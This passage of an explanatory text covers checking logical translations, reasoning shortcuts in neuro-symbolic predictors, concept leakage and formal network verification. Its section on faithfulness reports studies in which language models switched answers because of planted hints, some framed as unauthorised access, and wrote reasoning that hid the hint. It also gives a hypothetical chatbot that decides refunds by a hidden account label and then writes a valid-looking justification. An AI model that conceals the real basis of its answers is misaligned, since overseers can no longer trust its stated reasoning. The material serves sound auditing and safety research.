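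### A correct verdict on the wrong formula

Dana would have received the same answer if the model had mistranslated the policy. Here are three translations of sentence 2, with the verdict on whether the shop refunds an item after 19 days:

| Translation | Full-price lamp | Lamp bought on sale |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x (days(x) ≤ 30 ∧ ¬sale(x) → refund(x)) | Refund | Undetermined |
| ∀x (days(x) ≤ 30 → (refund(x) ↔ ¬sale(x))) | Refund | No refund |
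| ∀x (days(x) ≤ 30 → refund(x)) | Refund | Refund |

The first two are reasonable readings of "unless". The first leaves open whether sale items can be refunded, and the second rules it out. The third is wrong because it drops the exception. For Dana's full-price lamp, the solver correctly derives a refund from all three. The mistake appears only when someone returns a sale item and the checker approves a refund that the shop never promised.

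Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study this kind of error in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. They compare each translation with a reference formula that they treat as correct, using a solver to test whether each follows from the other. Both tests are necessary because the first formula in the table follows from the third, so testing only that direction would miss the dropped exception. The solver finds the error when it tests whether the third formula follows from the first, because a shop that refuses to refund a sale item after ten days obeys the first formula but not the third.

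In their main test set, 260 of 950 translations (27%) gave the same verdict as the reference without being equivalent to it. This shows that such errors are common in the output of real translators, but 27% is not a general error rate, because the set excludes translations that failed to run and some of the 260 may be reasonable alternative readings. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), most studies assess translations by whether they lead to the right verdict, which hides these errors.

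Brunello and colleagues also stress that a symbol's name does not fix its meaning. A solver treats refund(lamp) the same way as P(c). Suppose the shop refunds only lamps "in good condition", and Dana's lamp has a scratch. If the translator writes good_condition(lamp), the solver correctly derives a refund, but the translator has already assumed the disputed point, that a scratched lamp is in good condition. There is also not always a single right vocabulary. "Every student passed some exam" can become a formula with exams as separate objects, or one with a single predicate, passed_some_exam(x). Both are acceptable, but the second cannot express which exam a student passed.

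### How to catch a bad translation

LINC's majority vote on verdicts would not reveal the dropped exception, because all three translations give the same verdict on Dana's lamp. Comparing the formulas themselves would reveal it if at least one translation kept the exception. Automated Reasoning checks compare formulas this way, but only for translations of the chatbot's answer. If the compiled policy lacks the exception, even three perfect translations of the answer will lead to the same wrong approval.

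Singh and colleagues measured how well several methods distinguish faithful translations from unfaithful ones. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen faithful translation above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Solver's verdict alone | 0.50 |
| Translating back into prose | 0.58 |
| Vote among five translations | 0.86 |
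| Language model trained to detect mismatches | 0.96 |

Checking the verdict alone scores 0.50 by definition, because the unfaithful translations in the test all have the right verdict. The score for translating back comes from a different set of 488 translations. Singh and colleagues' trained model does worse on unfamiliar styles of problem, scoring 0.83 on one public collection and 0.64 on another. They also had a panel of language models decide what disputed sentences meant. Against the panel's majority, the trained model scored 0.68, while an ordinary language model acting as judge scored 0.78. The trained model had learned to predict agreement with the reference formula, which does not always match how a reader would understand the sentence.

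In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested back-translation on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate each rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. Two of the researchers are at Stanford University and one is independent, so the test came from outside the companies that built the models. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. If they weren't, a language model looked for the faulty step and repaired it, up to three times. Rules that still failed changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, according to a separate model that compared each original rule with its translation back into English.

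Passing is therefore evidence of a good translation, but Amrollahi and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee one. If the first translation omits the exception for sale items, the English version will be "the shop refunds any item that customers return within 30 days". Translating this into logic produces the same wrong formula, so the two formulas agree. Comparing the English version with the original policy would expose the error, but this again requires a person or a language model.

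Concrete examples can also expose errors. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes a method in which a model generates examples and a solver tests the formula against them. For the shop, an example in which a customer returns a sale item after ten days and is not promised a refund would reveal the dropped exception. But a model that overlooked the exception in the policy may also overlook it in its examples.

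*FOL-Proof* (2026) assumes that a sentence can have several acceptable readings. Its program certifies a formula that is equivalent to at least one of these readings, so it should accept either of the first two translations of "unless". If the search is inconclusive, the program abstains.

The remaining remedy is to have people review the rules. Automated Reasoning checks show each rule in logic for experts and in simple English for everyone else. Templates rather than a language model produce the English, so that the wording can't introduce new errors. A similar aid, which summarised computer access rules, raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93% in a user study reported in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025).

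### Lean and the statement of the theorem

Mathematicians use the strictest form of this check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed logical rules. It rejects a wrong step whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Someone who trusts the kernel and the axioms can accept the proof without reading it, but still has to read the theorem.

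A theorem can differ from what its author meant in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a warehouse's software never accepts orders for more items than are in stock, and states this as "stock minus orders is never negative". If the programmer declares both quantities as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. The kernel will correctly accept a proof of this theorem, because the theorem is true for any software, including software that accepts orders for five items when there are three.

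On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others.

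A computer has checked the steps of the formal proofs for the results with Lean versions. Mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript and that the result is new. OpenAI concedes that results without Lean versions may contain errors. It consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the manuscripts, but the group has not endorsed the findings, and many have not been verified by anyone outside the company, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The press describes the group as independent, but Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI formed it, so its independence is open to question.

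Lean also works outside mathematics if someone supplies the formal statements. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean to check whether an AI agent's next action complies with a policy that people have reviewed. Its guarantees hold only relative to the formal policy and the inputs the system trusts. In the refund example, Lean could prove that paying Dana complies with the formal policy, but the proof would assume that the order record and the translation of "unless" are correct.

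Most ordinary questions don't come with a formal policy. Mathematicians agree on exact definitions of their terms, and Lean's users have written thousands of these into a shared library, so every theorem about prime numbers can use the same definition of "prime". Terms like "good condition", "cheerful" and "safe" have no such definitions, and people who use them rely on context and on exceptions they have never listed. Refund policies and traffic laws are easier to formalise than most texts because their authors meant them as rules. If Dana asks whether she should buy another lamp from the same shop, a model can give sensible reasons, but there is no agreed statement for a solver or Lean to prove.

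## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

A reader can check a translation of Dana's refund policy by comparing each formula with the sentence it came from. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a predicate such as red_light(x) has no source sentence, because training determines what it responds to. Developers mostly train these systems on final answers alone, so the network can attach the name "red light" to something else and still answer correctly. Marconato and colleagues use the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a system's answers are accurate and comply with the rules, but it grounds its concepts incorrectly.

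### Two sums with sixty readings

Suppose a digit-addition system has only two training examples. One is a pair of images showing 4 and 5, with the label 9. The other shows 3 and 2, with the label 5. The network should learn to read each digit correctly, but it could instead learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would then calculate 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, getting both answers right while misreading all four digits.

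Two digits can add up to 9 in ten ways and to 5 in six, so 60 readings of the four digits fit the labels, and 59 of them are wrong. Marconato and colleagues, who give this example, also show that two more sums in the training data remove the ambiguity. If the data include 5 + 5 = 10, the network has to read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4. If they also include 5 + 3 = 8, it has to read 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2.

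Even without these examples, a test on new pairs would reveal the error. For 4 and 2, the system would calculate 3 + 4 and answer 7.

### A car that stops for the wrong reason

With the driving rule, no test of the answers reveals the error. Suppose the network reports a red light whenever an image shows a red light, a pedestrian or both, and never reports a pedestrian. The car still stops exactly when it should, because the rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike.

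For example, an image b might show a pedestrian on the crossing and a green light. The car would correctly stop, but the explanation given would be that the light was red.

A photo of a husky in snow would have exposed the wolf classifier's reliance on snowy backgrounds, but the driving system's error would remain even if the data included every possible image, because the error comes from the rule.

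It becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose developers put the same concept extractor into an ambulance and add a rule that in emergencies the ambulance may pass red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

| What the scene contains | What the network reports | Normal driving | Emergency | Correct in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
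| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

In an emergency, the ambulance drives towards every pedestrian, although the new rule is correct and the system applies it correctly. Nothing in the old answers showed that this would happen.

A formal proof wouldn't have given one either. A solver could prove that the system stops whenever pedestrian(x) is true, even in an emergency. But this network never sets pedestrian(x) to true, so the proof doesn't apply to any image that shows a pedestrian.

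### Why more data does not help

Training by maximum likelihood searches for the weights that make the correct answers in the training data as probable as possible. Let f(x) be the combination of concepts that an extractor f returns for image x, and let β(c) be the answer that the rules derive from a combination c. The intended extractor, f*, returns the concepts that are really there. Marconato and colleagues give a theorem for extractors that return probabilities. For extractors that are certain of their concepts, it reduces to this: f reaches the maximum likelihood exactly when

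β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every image x that can occur in training

Now suppose that two different combinations, c and c′, lead to the same answer, so that β(c) = β(c′). Changing the intended extractor to return c′ wherever it used to return c leaves the answer for every image the same. If c occurs in the training images, the changed extractor differs from the intended one but has the same likelihood, so training does not favor the intended one.

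The argument holds no matter how many images there are. It assumes that the network is flexible enough to compute the changed version and that training uses no information except the answers. Most remedies for shortcuts work by making one of these assumptions false.

If every combination has its own answer, the maximum-likelihood extractor is the intended one. The driving system would have this property if its answers were "go", "stop for a light", "stop for a pedestrian" and "stop for both". But anyone who labels images this way has already labelled the concepts, which is the work developers wanted to avoid.

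### Counting the wrong groundings

Every image falls into one of four true combinations: neither, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. We can describe what the network does by a mapping α from each true combination g to the one it reports. The mapping preserves every answer if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

"Neither" has to stay "neither", because no other combination leads to "go". Each of the other three combinations can map to any of those three, so 1¹ × 3³ = 27 mappings preserve every answer. One is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

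In general, according to Marconato and colleagues, M combinations that lead to the same answer contribute a factor of Mᴹ to the number of mappings. This number therefore grows quickly as concepts are added. If the system also has a concept for green lights, which the driving rule doesn't mention, six combinations lead to "stop" and two to "go", and the number of mappings rises from 27 to 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624.

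Some shortcuts are more dangerous than others. Of the 27 mappings, 15 let the ambulance drive on in at least one scene with a pedestrian. Another eight make it stop needlessly at a red light. The remaining four always give the right answer under both rules. One of these is the intended mapping, and the other three are shortcuts that are wrong only about whether a scene with a pedestrian also has a red light.

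The count drops to one if each concept has its own detector, which receives only the evidence for that concept. Suppose the red-light detector receives only the part of the image showing the traffic light, and the pedestrian detector only the part showing the road. Each detector can be right, be reversed, always report "yes" or always report "no", which makes 16 possible pairs. When there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, both must report "no", which excludes "reversed" and "always yes". When there is only a pedestrian, the red-light detector reports "no", so the pedestrian detector must report "yes" to stop the car. The same argument applies to a scene with only a red light, so the only pair that passes is the one in which both detectors are right.

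### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network may not learn a shortcut even when one is possible. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks learn them, using DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks.

They began with the addition of two digits. They trained each type of system on all 100 pairs of digits, repeating the training until they had 30 models that fitted the answers almost perfectly. When the network could process both images together, 97% of the DeepProbLog models had learned a shortcut, as had 83% of those with the semantic loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. For example, such a network can report 0 and 8 for every pair that adds up to 8. When the same network had to read each image separately, none of the models had a shortcut, so training on all pairs rules out misreadings only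 for networks that read the digits one at a time.

In a harder version, the networks still read each digit separately, but the training data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could read every even digit as an odd one and every odd digit as an even one, and still get every sum in these pairs right. For example, 12 can be 4 + 8 or 5 + 7.

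The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, the dataset of dashcam images behind the simplified driving example. The full task has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for both tasks:

| Task | System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd pairs | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
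| Even and odd pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog, rewarded for varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

On the digit task, two of the systems got nearly every sum right but nearly every digit wrong. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog without concept labels reported the same combination of concepts for some actions whatever the scene contained, so its explanation for each of these actions would never change.

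Concept labels raised the concept score on BDD-OIA by 21 points, so the images contain concept information that ordinary training had failed to use. But the score was still only 60.5, which means shortcuts can't account for all the errors. Some labels are also poor. In many images where the car could turn left, annotators had marked the concepts needed for that decision as absent.

### Rules that a network satisfies by avoiding them

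A network can also satisfy a rule without learning the concept the rule is meant to teach. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier trained without labels for the digit 6. Instead, the developers supply the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the original is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. The condition is then always false, so the rule is true for every image, and the network learns nothing about what a 6 looks like.

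Training can get stuck there. In Logic Tensor Networks, making an implication's conclusion truer raises the implication's value only in proportion to how true the condition is. Once the condition's value falls to 0, the score for "6" no longer affects the rule's value, so the rule provides no gradient for changing that score.

Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule to the driving system that a light can't be red and green at once, but the same escape weakens this remedy. A network that labels a pedestrian as a red light breaks the rule when the image also shows a green light, whereas a network that never reports green lights satisfies it on every image. Developers can detect this avoidance by counting how often the network makes a rule's condition true on images where it should be true, though this requires some labelled images.

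Takemura and Inoue report that tying each network output to a single basic statement in the logic program reduced both this problem and the misreading of digits. Their tests used variants of the handwritten-digit data, so it is unclear how much tying outputs this way would help with street scenes.

### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

Developers can look for shortcuts before training, because the number of shortcuts depends on the rules and the training examples. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, examine how difficult this search is. They assume that each network output reliably detects something, and ask which names the outputs could have without breaking a rule. This question is narrower than the one that gave 27 mappings. If we allow only one-to-one naming, the driving rule has a single shortcut, which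 swaps "pedestrian" and "red light".

They prove three results about the worst case:

- Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One wrong naming that fits all the rules proves that a task has shortcuts, and a program can check it quickly. For the opposite conclusion, nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every task.
- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true.
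- Finding the smallest set of additional constraints that removes every shortcut is NP-hard. No known method does this quickly for every task.

The proofs for deciding and counting concern one-to-one namings, while the one for repair allows several outputs to share a name.

A quick test for shortcuts is to exchange two names at a time and check that each exchange breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that a shortcut-free task always passes this test, but a task that passes can still have shortcuts. Suppose a system's only rules are that green follows red, amber follows green, and red follows amber. Exchanging any two names breaks a rule, so the task passes. But if the network calls red "green", green "amber" and amber "red", it obeys all three rules while misidentifying every light.

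They also applied a solver to eight tasks from rsbench, a collection of tests for reasoning shortcuts that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024. The search stopped once it had found 10,000 shortcuts. The last column shows how many outputs a simple repair procedure had to fix to their intended names, one after another, before no shortcut remained:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Outputs fixed |
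|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (shapes, reduced version) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

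On BDD-OIA, the procedure had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules did not reduce the number of concepts it had to name individually. However, the tests on shapes and driving used only two to eight artificial examples per task. A real training set would exclude some of these shortcuts, and a better procedure might need to fix fewer outputs.

The two failures are puzzling. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on SDD-OIA to weak constraints, but fixing all 21 outputs leaves only the intended naming, no matter how weak the constraints are. On CLE4EVR, choosing at random which outputs to fix succeeded in 80% of runs, after fixing about seven of the eight outputs.

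Every search took about half a second or less. This speed is encouraging for finding shortcuts, but it is little evidence about ruling them out, because the large tasks had so many shortcuts that the solver soon reached its limit. The solver ruled out shortcuts only for the one-to-one versions of two tasks with four and five outputs.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some of the training images. In the worst case, a flexible network could get every labelled combination of concepts right and still get the others wrong, so developers would have to label every combination. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, that means labelling more than two million combinations.

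A few well-chosen labels can sometimes be enough to identify the intended reading. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a system is given only that the first and fourth digits add up to 3, as do the second and third. Eight readings that assign each image a different digit fit these sums. Labelling the first image as 0 leaves two readings, and labelling either image in the other pair leaves one. In general, with k shortcuts and r possible labels per image, identifying the intended reading takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. Here k is 7, so the minimum is log₄ 8 = 1.5, or two labels. But this assumes that the network treats all images of the same digit alike, and a real network may read the labelled 0 correctly and another 0 incorrectly.

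Andolfi and Giunchiglia also proposed a way to reduce labelling in 2025. Their method gives the network a handful of labelled examples of each concept and has it classify new images by their similarity to those examples. According to Marconato and colleagues, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling, provided that the network represents images of different concepts as clearly separate groups. Images of street scenes may not form such groups. In Marconato and colleagues' comparison of remedies, four had been tried by researchers on BDD-OIA, including full concept labels and this method, and none eliminated its shortcuts.

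Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. For the two sums, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the products, 4 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 2 = 6. This reduces the 60 readings to four, not to one as they claim, because the order of the digits doesn't matter in addition or multiplication, so the network could still swap 4 with 5 or 2 with 3. Also asking whether the first or second digit in each pair is larger would leave only the intended reading.

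In Marconato and colleagues' experiments with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits was 0% after training on sums, 38% after training on products, and 99.8% after training on both. In the driving example, training on ordinary and emergency driving together would reduce the 27 mappings to four. Developers need correct answers for every additional task and have to find tasks that distinguish the right concepts.

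Separate extractors need no additional labels, and they eliminated the shortcuts when the training data contained all pairs of digits. But the digits come in separate images, while pedestrians and traffic lights appear in the same one, so someone would first have to find the traffic light to send the right part of the image to the red-light detector. Separate extractors also failed when the data contained only even and odd pairs. With those pairs, DeepProbLog reached a concept score of 96% only after the researchers added concept labels, a reward for varied concepts and a requirement that the network reconstruct the image. With the same combination, the semantic loss reached only 47%.

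Some tasks remain ambiguous even when the network reads each symbol separately and the data are complete. If the task is to tell whether two bits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 is always right. The same swap always gives the wrong answer when the task is to tell whether three bits contain an odd number of ones.

### Reporting doubt about a concept

If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to make the system assign low confidence to the concepts it affects. One way is to train several predictors from different starting points until all give accurate answers, then compare their concepts. Suppose half of them detect a red light in image b and the other half a pedestrian. Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5, so an auditor can see that neither is reliable, even though every predictor outputs that the car should stop. BEARS, a method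 that Marconato and colleagues published in 2024, uses such an ensemble.

If accurate predictors disagree, the task has shortcuts. Agreement doesn't rule shortcuts out, because all the predictors may have learned the same one. Training several networks also multiplies the compute needed, and disagreement doesn't identify which concept is right.

A single network usually can't represent this kind of doubt. In 2025 van Krieken and colleagues traced the problem to the assumption that concepts are independent, which DeepProbLog also makes. Suppose what a network detects in image b could be named either "pedestrian" or "red light", and the network assigns 0.5 to each. A system that treats the two as independent calculates a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 probability that neither is present, so the probability of "stop" is only 0.75. If the network instead assigns 1 to either name, the probability of "stop"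 rises to 1. Training therefore rewards the network for choosing a name, even when the data favours neither.

### Concepts from a pretrained model

Large pretrained models are a cheaper source of concept labels. They learned from text and images made by people, so their use of the word "pedestrian" already has some connection with ours. A developer could prompt such a model to classify whether each training image shows a pedestrian and use the outputs as labels.

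Marconato and colleagues warn that this can introduce many errors, and cite studies from 2025 in which such models misidentified even basic concepts. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to check a sample of their labels. Occasional random errors should do limited damage, because a network that systematically takes pedestrians for red lights would still contradict most of the labels. Systematic errors are worse, because if the pretrained model overlooks pedestrians at night, the driving network can learn to do the same and report another reason for the car to stop.

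The pretrained model can also provide labels for testing, but then its errors affect the test. The most reliable check is to have people label images that the network has not seen, and to compare the network's concepts with those labels. This takes far fewer labels than training. For the driving system, the test images should include pedestrians at green lights, and red lights at empty crossings, since only such images show whether the network can tell pedestrians from red lights.

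### When a shortcut does no harm

Marconato and colleagues point out that systems with shortcuts can still be useful. They can be just as accurate as systems without shortcuts, and an inference layer that guarantees compliance with the rules still does so. This is a good defence of a system if people use only its answers, on the same kind of data and under the same rules as in training. For example, a device that beeps when the driver should stop can be useful even if it classifies pedestrians as red lights.

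The guarantee of compliance covers only the concepts that the network reports. It ensures that the car stops whenever the network reports pedestrian(x) as true, but it doesn't ensure that the car stops for a person the network fails to detect.

The defence doesn't cover uses that depend on what the concepts mean, such as explaining a decision, proving that a system is safe for pedestrians, or reusing the extractor in an ambulance. Another such use is correcting a concept by hand, an advantage of neuro-symbolic predictors in the digit example. An auditor who looks at image b will notice that the light is green and may change red_light(b) to false. The system then recalculates its answer and, because the network has not reported a pedestrian, tells the car to go.

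## Whether the displayed chain produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. Given image b, which shows a pedestrian, the driving system stops and reports a red light. That premise is false, but the explanation is faithful because the system did derive "stop" from red_light(b). A chain with true premises and valid steps is still unfaithful if something else produced the answer.

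### Computed, reconstructed or reported

In a DeepProbLog program, the chain computes the answer. If someone deletes the rule about red lights, the car no longer stops at them, because nothing else in the system could make it stop.

Researchers can also build a chain afterwards for a network that computed its answer without one. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, trained a small network to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They then trained a decision tree to imitate the network and turned each of the tree's 14 paths into a rule. They kept the four most influential rules, which classified 92% of the test cases correctly, compared with 94% for the network.

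The two figures are close, but they don't measure how often the rules and the network agree. With two possible answers, the two could disagree on as few as 2% of cases, or on as many as 14% if they make their mistakes on different patients. On a second task, predicting diabetes, the network was right in 77% of cases and a set of eight rules in 73%, so they could disagree on 4% to 50% of cases. Alsowail and colleagues define the right measure, the share of cases in which the tree and the network give the same answer, but their table of final results doesn't include it. They also warn that the rules don't represent the network exactly.

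One of the selection methods drops three rules because doing so raises accuracy from 89% to 92%. The remaining rules are more accurate, but they don't necessarily describe the network better, because a faithful rule has to repeat the network's mistakes. The last step is to build the selected rules into a new network that computes its answers from them. The rules faithfully explain this new network, but they don't explain the original network's decisions.

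A language model that writes out its reasoning may have worked out the answer by writing those sentences, or it may have settled on the answer first and then written sentences that support it. The text can look the same in both cases.

### A valid argument for an answer chosen on other grounds

Suppose the shop's chatbot approves refunds for customers whose accounts carry the label "loyal customer" and refuses everyone else. Dana's account has the label, so the chatbot settles on "yes" and then writes its four sentences about the 19 days, the policy and the full price. A solver approves the reply because the premises are true and the conclusion follows, although none of the facts in the reply influenced the decision.

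Eli bought the same lamp at full price and also returned it after 19 days, but his account has no label, so the chatbot decides to refuse. A refusal doesn't follow from the order record and the policy, so the solver rejects the chatbot's argument. The check protects Eli because the policy determines the answer in his case.

Suppose the policy also lets the shop decide freely whether to refund items returned after more than 30 days. The chatbot can then grant one late refund and refuse another because the policy permits both, and a solver will confirm that both decisions comply. To find out what role the label plays, an auditor has to compare customers who differ only in whether they have it.

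### Hints that the written reasoning omits

To test whether the displayed chain produced the answer, researchers add a hint to a question and observe whether the answer changes. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. The hint was either a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always A or an answer suggested by the user. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible reasons for the wrong options. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations and found one that mentioned the hint.

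Those models answered after a short explanation. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint and proceeded as follows:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
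4. Count how often the written reasoning in these cases acknowledges using the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, after correction for switches expected by chance. When the prompt presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that a chain discloses what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues also tested whether further training on difficult tasks would raise the acknowledgement rate. It rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

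If the model doesn't mention the hint in this test, that is strong evidence that its written reasoning is incomplete, because the researchers know that the hint was there and that the answer changed with it. Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since the model may still have left out something else that mattered. Models can also often answer the questions in this test without much writing. When a problem requires many intermediate results, the model may need the written steps to reach the answer.

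In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested models by changing their written reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the text did not produce it. Changing the reasoning often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely did on others.

The two models Chen and colleagues tested date from early 2025, so the percentages don't carry over to current models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that people can learn less about what it is doing from its written reasoning. A July 2026 review by Stan and colleagues lists verifying generated rationales and measuring causal faithfulness at scale among the field's open problems.

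### Concept values that carry more than their names

A neuro-symbolic predictor avoids this difficulty because it computes its answer only from the concepts. But if the concepts have graded values, the inference layer may receive more information than the concept names suggest.

Suppose developers train the driving system's inference layer together with its concept extractor instead of writing the rule themselves. The extractor returns 0.01 for "pedestrian" when the road is empty and 0.04 when a fallen tree blocks it. An auditor would read both values as "no pedestrian." But the inference layer can learn to stop the car at 0.04, so the car stops for fallen trees using a concept meant to detect people. Researchers call this concept leakage. The auditor sees the chain "no pedestrian, no red light, stop," which doesn't explain why the car stopped.

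In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network to estimate two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". A second classifier then used only these two values to predict whether a digit was even or odd. The test images contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image, and a classifier that relied on what the concepts mean could only have guessed. The second classifier did clearly better than guessing. One plausible reason is that a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even very low values for "this is a 4" contain information about the digit's shape.

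The obvious remedy is to round every concept to true or false before the inference layer receives it. In the digit experiment, both concepts would then be false for every test image, and accuracy would fall to chance. The loss is smaller when the concepts cover most of what the answer depends on. Havasi and colleagues argued in 2022 that concept-based systems with true-or-false values are less accurate mainly because developers give them too few concepts, or because their extractors can't represent how the concepts depend on one another. When they fixed both problems, their systems were nearly as accurate as systems that leak.

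The rules in *From MLPs to Logic* show roughly how much accuracy rounding can lose. Each condition is true or false depending on whether a measurement passes a threshold, so the rules can't use how far the value lies above or below it. On the two medical tasks, the complete rule sets were both about 5 percentage points less accurate than the original networks, and the selected sets were 2 and 4 points less accurate. These rules used measurements that had already been taken, though, and the loss may be larger when a network must first recognise the concepts in an image. Rounding also doesn't fully prevent a network from passing on other information. The 21 concepts in BDD-OIA, for example, have about two million combinations, and a network could use some that never occur in real scenes to encode that information.

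### Writing a network as constraints

An auditor can also skip the displayed chain and prove properties of the network's own computation, because a network is a set of equations that a solver can work with directly.

Take a toy network that receives the brightness of three pixels, each from 0 to 1. Pixel x₁ lies on the red lamp of a traffic light, and x₂ and x₃ lie on the left and right brake lights of the car in front. The network has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and a score s:

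- h₁ = max(0, x₁)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1)
- s = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1

The car stops if s is greater than 0. The function max(0, z), called ReLU, turns negative values into zero. In the image we want to explain, all three pixels have the value 1. Both hidden neurons then also have the value 1, so s = 3 and the car stops.

The first and last lines of arithmetic are easy for a solver, since x₁ is never negative and the score is a plain sum. The bend in the second neuron requires an "or". If z stands for x₂ + x₃ − 1, the constraint is

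(z ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ h₂ = z)

To prove that the car stops whenever the red lamp is fully lit, the solver receives these constraints, the pixel ranges, x₁ = 1, and s ≤ 0, which is the opposite of the desired result. It then searches for values that satisfy all of them. None exist, because the score s is 1 + 2h₂ when x₁ = 1, and h₂ can't be negative. The network's equations and x₁ = 1 therefore entail "stop", in the same sense that lines 1 and 2 of the first driving chain do.

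Each ReLU neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. Solvers can discard many cases at once, but no known method is fast for every network, because checking a property of such a network is NP-complete (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022, *VeriX*).

### The features that force an answer

The proof about the red lamp is already an explanation, because it identifies a part of the input that is enough for the answer. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) introduced this approach for neural networks. The general definition needs an input x, a region R of other inputs that the auditor wants to consider, and a set A of features, such as pixels. A is an abductive explanation if

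∀x′ in R: (x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in A) → answer(x′) = answer(x)

In words, if the features in A keep their values, the answer stays the same however the other features vary within R. The set of all features always satisfies this, so the useful explanations are the small ones. An explanation is minimal if removing any single feature from it would break the guarantee. It is minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

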